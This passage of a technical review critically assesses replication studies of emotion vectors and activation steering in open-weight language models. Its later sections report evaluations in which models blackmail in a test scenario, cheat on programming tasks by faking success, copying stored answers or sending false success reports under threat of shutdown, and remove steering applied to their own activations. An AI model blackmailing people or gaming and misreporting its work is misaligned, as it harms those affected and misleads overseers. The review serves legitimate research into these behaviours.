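The second component matched human ratings of arousal less well, and the match depended on which model wrote the stories. On Apertus's stories, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model. On Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma, well below the 0.66 reported for Claude. Because Gemma's stories raised the correlation in both models, the difference probably comes from the stories and not from a model processing its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily detail, but they did not test this.

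*Gemotions*, an independent project, repeated the extraction at nearly full scale in Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories written by another Google model. Its write-up, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), describes the first component as valence at all 11 layers examined, from 8% to 92% of the way through the model. The project gives no correlation with human ratings for this component, though its description seems to contradict the result for the smaller Gemma model. It reports that the component explains 32–39% of the variance at each layer, which measures the component's size but doesn't show what it represents.

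Related emotion words tend to have similar vectors. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and automatic clustering produced groups such as joy, fear and fatigue. The second principal component separated stubborn and vindictive emotions from serene and nostalgic ones, so it did not match arousal well.

The project's test on outside text is less convincing. On both web pages and conversations with chatbots, the four highest average readings were for "reflective", "lonely", "desperate" and "grief-stricken", in that order. The write-up treats this agreement as a sign that the vectors capture properties of the text, but web pages and requests to a chatbot are unlikely to express the same amount of desperation. The readings are measured relative to the average emotional story, and ordinary text presumably differs from such stories in many consistent ways. Any vector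 that happens to point along that difference will give a high reading on almost all ordinary text, which would produce the same ranking in both collections.

Van der Ben and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found related structure. Sun and colleagues found a roughly circular arrangement of emotions in Llama and Qwen models, and changed refusal and sycophancy by steering along valence and arousal. Choi and Weber found coherent emotion representations in Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama. The valence axis is therefore the original finding that researchers have reproduced most readily in other models. It is also the least surprising, because similar structure could come from the meanings of the words in the stories.

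### Detecting emotions in Llama 3.1 8B

Hong, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, published an individual report on his attempt with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He used about 205,000 stories, as many as the original study. He also tested messages that implied one of 12 emotions without naming it, and the intended emotion's vector gave the highest reading in 9 cases. A third of the 171 vectors had the word for their emotion among the 20 tokens they promoted most.

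He also repeated the test in which only a number changes, such as the dose of Tylenol. Six kinds of message and four emotions gave 24 trends, of which 19 went the expected way. Twenty of the 24 were strong, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. The four emotions in each message are not independent, since a rise in "afraid" usually comes with a fall in "calm".

Hong calls these readings cosine similarities, but some range from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine can't fall outside −1 to 1. They are presumably projections, which depend on the length of the activation. This would explain why they look much larger than the readings from Claude, and would probably not change the direction of the trends. These results support the claim that emotion vectors in a much smaller model respond to what a message implies.

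### Preferences that moved the wrong way

Hong's results on preferences in unsteered Llama closely resemble those for Claude. Llama ranked helpful activities far above unsafe ones. Its Elo scores for the 64 activities correlated with readings of the "content" vector at 0.70 and the "hostile" vector at −0.71.

Hong also tested steering in Llama by adding 35 vectors, one at a time, to the words of half the activities, at strength 0.5 and layer 21 of 32. In Claude, vectors whose readings went with higher preference also tended to raise preference when added, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama, such vectors tended to lower preference, with a correlation of −0.962, and only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction.

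Hong takes the size of this correlation as confirmation that the vectors have a robust causal effect, but the effect was tiny. The "content" vector lowered the average score of the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, which would reduce a 50% chance of being chosen to 49.3%. The "hostile" vector raised the average by 0.7 points. The corresponding changes in Claude were hundreds of points.

Tiny effects can produce a very strong correlation if the vectors share one main direction. Suppose every pleasant emotion's vector is v and every unpleasant one's is −v. If adding v happens to lower the scores by one point and adding −v raises them by one point, the correlation is exactly −1. If the effects were reversed, it would be +1. In either case, the 35 emotions would amount to one observation repeated 35 times. Hong also chose the emotions whose readings had the strongest correlations with preference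 in either direction, which favours strongly pleasant and unpleasant ones.

He attributes the reversed sign to a pleasant vector making Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly. Helpful activities gain points, but the aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones lose so many that the average falls. As evidence, he cites an earlier run with the same model, 30 emotions and only four categories of activity, in which all ten vectors tested worked in the expected direction. The "grateful" vector changed scores by +0.5 in the earlier run and by −4.5 in the later one, although the vectors from the two runs were nearly the same.

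The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. In an Elo system, an activity gains points only when another loses them, and the eight category averages in Hong's report average 1,000, the starting score. The steered group's average can therefore fall only if its activities lose points to unsteered ones. An average drop of 4.6 points across 32 activities totals 147 points. Twelve of the 32 belong to the aversive, misaligned and unsafe categories. If only those 12 changed, they lost about 12 points each, which would change an even choice from 50% to about 48%, too small a shift to call an aggressive rejection. If they lost 100 points each, the other 20 must have gained about 53 each.

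The changes by category would show whether the explanation is right, but Hong does not report them. He writes that most activities fell with the "content" vector. Only 12 of the 32 steered activities belong to those three categories, so some from other categories must also have fallen, which counts against the explanation. The change between the two runs is evidence that the sign depends on the choice of activities. But effects of +0.5 and −4.5 are so close to zero that the sign could also depend on small details of the test. Hong did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, so it is unclear whether any disturbance of that size would have moved the scores as much.

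Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of scores, which he puts at 690 points compared with about 2,500 for Claude. The narrower range explains only a small part of the difference. Dividing Claude's change of 212 points by 3.6, the ratio of the two ranges, gives 59 points, but Llama's change was 4.6. The ratio is also too large, because 690 is the range of Llama's category averages, while Claude's range covers individual activities. On Hong's plots, Llama's individual activities range from about 400 to 1,600.

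### Choices after the steering has stopped

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested preferences with better controls in seven open models. They computed a single vector, rather than one per emotion, by subtracting the average activation on passages about four unpleasant states, such as dread, from the average on passages about four pleasant ones, such as serenity. They also removed the main components of activations on neutral text.

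The model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and writes about its experience in each. The researchers steer the model during its visits to one zone, then switch the steering off and ask which zone it would like to continue in. Steering towards pleasant states made the model choose the steered zone more often. This could be because its descriptions of that zone were more cheerful, and it could still read them when it chose.

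To remove this influence, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only at the tokens about one zone. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and later tokens use them through attention. The text was therefore identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. They measured

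effect = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

where m is the log-probability of choosing the steered zone minus that of choosing the other zone. The preference grew with the steering strength in five of the seven models. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, where the effect was not robust.

Like the original preference test, this design adds a vector to the words that describe an option and then has the model choose. It also includes random vectors, which the original lacked, and it is better evidence than Hong's study that steering can change an open model's preferences in the expected direction. But its vector contrasts pleasant with unpleasant states in general, so it does not show that different emotions have different effects.

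Berg and Kaiser also asked whose state the vector represents. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Steering changed the model's prediction of what a third person would choose, even if that person had visited neither zone. The model seems to treat the added valence as a property of the zone rather than as a memory of its own feelings. This fits the original finding that emotion vectors are not specific to the assistant.

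The developers of OLMo-2-32B also released versions from earlier stages of its training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning, and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation. But in Claude, steering had affected the base model's preferences much as it affected the finished model's. The tests differ too much to compare directly, since a base model may be poor at following the instructions about zones.

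In a further experiment, the OLMo model had a tool for removing an "adjustment" to its activations but no explanation of what the adjustment did. The model regularly removed steering towards unpleasant states, more often when the steering was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random directions. It did not tend to add steering towards pleasant states.

### Blackmail in Gemma 4 31B

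The Gemotions project also repeated the blackmail scenario, adding vectors at layer 40 of 60. Dejan AI, which published the project, reports 100 runs for each condition. The model blackmailed in 82 runs when steered towards "calm", 86 without steering, 89 when steered towards "desperate" and 91 when steered away from "calm".

The order is the predicted one, but the differences are small. The largest gap is between steering towards and away from "calm". If the true rate were the same in both conditions, the best estimate of it would be 86.5%, and the gap in units of its standard error would be

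z = (0.91 − 0.82) / √(0.865 × 0.135 × 2/100) ≈ 1.9

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time in a single planned comparison. But four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and the largest gap would reach this size by chance about a quarter of the time. The predicted order is only weak evidence, because if the four conditions had no real differences, "calm" would still come lowest and no steering second lowest about one time in twelve. The three-point increase with "desperate" has a z of only about 0.6. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take around 1,900 runs per condition.

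*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* attributes the limited visible effect to the high starting rate of 86%. That could limit only increases, since the rate had plenty of room to fall. In Claude, steering towards "calm" at a nominally equal strength eliminated blackmail in the main version of the scenario. Even for increases, the explanation is incomplete. The "desperate" vector raised Claude's rate from 22% to 72%, an increase of about 2.2 in log-odds. The same shift from 86% would give about 98%, rather than 89%.

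Weaker steering might explain the difference. The project gives the steering strength only as a coefficient of 0.05. If this coefficient multiplied the vector itself rather than the average length of the activations, the steering could have been much weaker than in Claude.

### Cheating in small models

Two other projects looked at cheating. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) tested the 0.8-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 on four programming tasks with no honest solution. His vectors come from giving the model feedback in different tones, rather than from emotional stories. He subtracted the model's average activation after calm feedback from its average after feedback that put it under pressure.

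The feedback itself had a clear effect. In the smaller model, 11 of 20 replies showed signs of a shortcut after the pressure message, compared with none after the calm one. But the pressure message also permitted a narrow shortcut, so the vector may represent permission as much as pressure.

For the steering test, Usman asked the models four questions, each with an honest answer and a shortcut. The table shows how likely the models were to choose the shortcut.

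| Model | No steering | Towards pressure | Towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

The larger model moved as expected, and the smaller one moved the opposite way. Usman suggests that the direction may be more useful for steering in the larger model, but warns that four questions may be too few.

A more specific reason for doubt is that the shortcut was always option B and he added the vector at the last layer, where it can only change next-token scores directly. The test therefore measured little more than whether each vector happened to favour the letter B over the letter A, so a reversal between two models is unsurprising.

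The other project, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, is a post about Gemma-2-2B submitted to the forum LessWrong. The forum automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with language models, so it has even less standing than a preprint. Nobody had trained this model to cheat. In the test scenario, the model has failed a programming task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can either try honestly or use a forbidden trick to pass. The author steered the model with a combination of "calm" and "confident" and had Claude models judge 50 replies in each condition. The table shows the share they judged to be cheating.

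| Trick available | Strength −0.15 | No steering | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting to fake success | 4% | 26% | 31% | 44% |
| Copy the answer from a stored file | 0% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Send a false report of success | – | 56% | – | 43% |

With the first trick, steering towards calm and confidence increased cheating, whereas the "calm" vector reduced it in Claude. Confidence may be responsible for the increase, since "calm" alone had no clear effect with this trick. With the stored file, steering in either direction greatly reduced cheating, which looks more like a general disturbance of the plan than an effect of the emotion. The post also reports that either adding or removing a single sparse autoencoder feature raised cheating by about 25 percentage points, which the author attributes to disrupted deliberation.

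The author also trained linear probes on the model's replies to predict cheating, then subtracted the probes' directions while the model wrote new replies. This did not clearly change how often the model cheated. Five of the six differences were at most 10 percentage points, whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 judged the replies. But with 30 to 50 replies per condition, the uncertainty on each difference was about 20 to 25 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The two judges also agreed only moderately about which replies involved cheating.

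These probes predicted cheating, not emotion, so subtracting them does not test whether emotion vectors normally contribute to cheating, and the result does not contradict the steering results in Claude. It is another case in which a direction predicts a behaviour but fails to control it. A separate vector, computed from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions by AI agents, could increase or decrease cheating in most of the versions tested. Because vectors other than emotion vectors can also change this behaviour, it is harder to attribute a change to emotion.

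### A success measure that addition guarantees

In the preprint *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Jeong measured success mainly by the rise in the activation's projection on the emotion vector, and the projection moved in the intended direction in every model.

Most or all of this agreement follows from the addition itself, as it would with any vector. Jeong added the vector at every layer, in proportion to the length of the activations there. If the layers' own updates stay the same, the projection at a given layer rises by

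s(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₗ)

where s is the strength, Nₖ is the average length of the activations at layer k, and l is the layer at which one measures. Suppose that the length is 40 at every layer and s is 0.02. Each layer then adds 0.8, and after 14 layers the projection is 11.2 higher.

The guaranteed part also depends on the length of the activations, which can differ greatly between models. The reported rises range from about 16 in Llama 3.2 3B to 7,591 in Gemma 3 1B. Jeong attributes much of this variation to activations that nearly all point in one direction, but differences in length alone could also produce a large range.

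The figures may still be somewhat informative. At equal strength, the guaranteed part of the rise is the same for every emotion, and Jeong's strengths in this comparison differed by a factor of 1.5 at most. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, the rise was 1,337 for "calm" and 7,591 for "happy", so something besides the guaranteed part must have contributed. Steering with random vectors would show how much of each rise is specific to an emotion.

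A better test in the same preprint ran a separate emotion classifier on the text the models wrote. In 37 of 40 comparisons, the classifier's scores moved in the expected direction. In GPT-2, for example, raising the strength of steering towards "calm" from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger from 94.5% to 4.1%. These results support the modest claim that emotion vectors change the tone of text even in very small models. However, steering often made the text worse. At strength 0.05, the Llama and Qwen models became incoherent, and Gemma 3 1B repeated words such as "contentment". Qwen also produced Chinese words related to the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when steered towards "hostile".

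Jeong also reports that Anthropic's method failed to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions in small models, because no opposite pair, such as happy and sad, had a negative cosine similarity. But Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions. Subtracting the average over the emotions makes the vectors sum to zero, so 20 vectors of equal length would have an average cosine similarity between pairs of −1/19, or about −0.05. Jeong's averages were between 0.36 and 0.67, so the vectors still had much in common. The lack of negative values may therefore be due to the choice of baseline rather than the size of the models.

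### Emotion vectors from faces and scenes

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled steering study in this group, using models that read both images and text. Their preprint, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They followed the original method closely but used seven sources: stories from three different models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes.

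In one experiment, researchers added emotion vectors at strength 0.5 to the activations for pictures of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors perpendicular to the emotion vectors, had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's judgement of the emotion for 47% of the faces and its judgement of the person's gender for only 2%, so the effect was fairly specific to emotion.

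Xing and colleagues also removed the part of the activations that lay along any of the six vectors. This harmed emotion recognition much more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, which is evidence that the models normally use these directions to recognise emotions in faces.

Vectors from stories and from images had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 for the same emotion, but they had similar effects when used to steer judgements of faces. Low cosine similarity is weak evidence, then, that two vectors do different things. Judging a face is also very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone, although steering did change related judgements. Anger and fear moved answers towards "dangerous", and happiness moved them towards "safe".

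### What the differences between the studies can explain

The studies differ from the original in several ways at once. The table shows how the steering experiments differ from one another.

| Study | Type of publication | Where the researchers added the vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | Individual report | One layer, two-thirds through | 0.5 of average activation length |
| Berg and Kaiser | Preprint | Middle layer | Set separately for each model |
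| *Gemotions* | Individual project | One layer, two-thirds through | Coefficient of 0.05 |
| Usman | Preprint | Last layer, last token | 4 units |
| *Emotion steering moves cheat* | Rejected forum post | One layer, 65% through | Up to 0.15 of activation length |
| Jeong | Preprint | Every layer | 0.005 to 0.05 of activation length |
| Xing and colleagues | Preprint | Same layer as the vectors, usually two-thirds through | 0.5 of average activation length |

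**Model size** does not consistently predict the results. Llama 3.1 8B showed a robust effect on choices in Berg and Kaiser's study, while two models with 27 and 32 billion parameters did not. The weak blackmail result came from a 31-billion-parameter model. Small models might lack some of the structure found in Claude, but models of different sizes also differ in their training data and post-training. Only running the same tests on models from one family could isolate the effect of size. Usman's comparison of two versions of Qwen comes closest, but its steering test was too weak.

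**Quantisation** means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The Gemotions project ran its model at 4 bits and argued that this did no damage, partly because the activations keep full precision. But the model computes those activations with rounded weights, so rounding could have changed the starting rate of blackmail or weakened the steering. Rounding cannot explain differences between the four conditions, because all four used the same rounded weights. Running the same conditions at full precision would be a simple check.

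The source of the stories affects how the vectors are arranged. Changing the source changed the arousal results in both models that van der Ben and colleagues tested. Xing and colleagues found that it altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. Story source is a less likely explanation for Hong's reversal, because his vectors had the expected relation to preferences before steering and the reversal appeared only when he steered with them.

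The choice of layer could account for some failures. The Gemma-4-E4B result shows that using the same relative depth as the original study does not guarantee a comparable vector. Hong also steered only one layer, whereas the original preference test steered a range of middle layers. This difference could make his effects smaller, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse them.

**Strength** is the hardest difference to judge, because the same number can mean different amounts of steering. A strength of 0.05 at each of 28 layers is a much larger total push than 0.05 at one layer, and Usman's 4 units cannot be converted without the length of the activations. Too weak a push could explain the small changes in blackmail, while too strong a push could disrupt a plan or reverse an effect, as when the "angry" vector first raised and then lowered blackmail in Claude as its strength increased.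 Hong and the Gemotions project each tested a single strength, so their results cannot separate these possibilities from a real difference between the models. Testing a range of strengths, with random vectors of the same length at each one, would separate them without new stories or emotion vectors.
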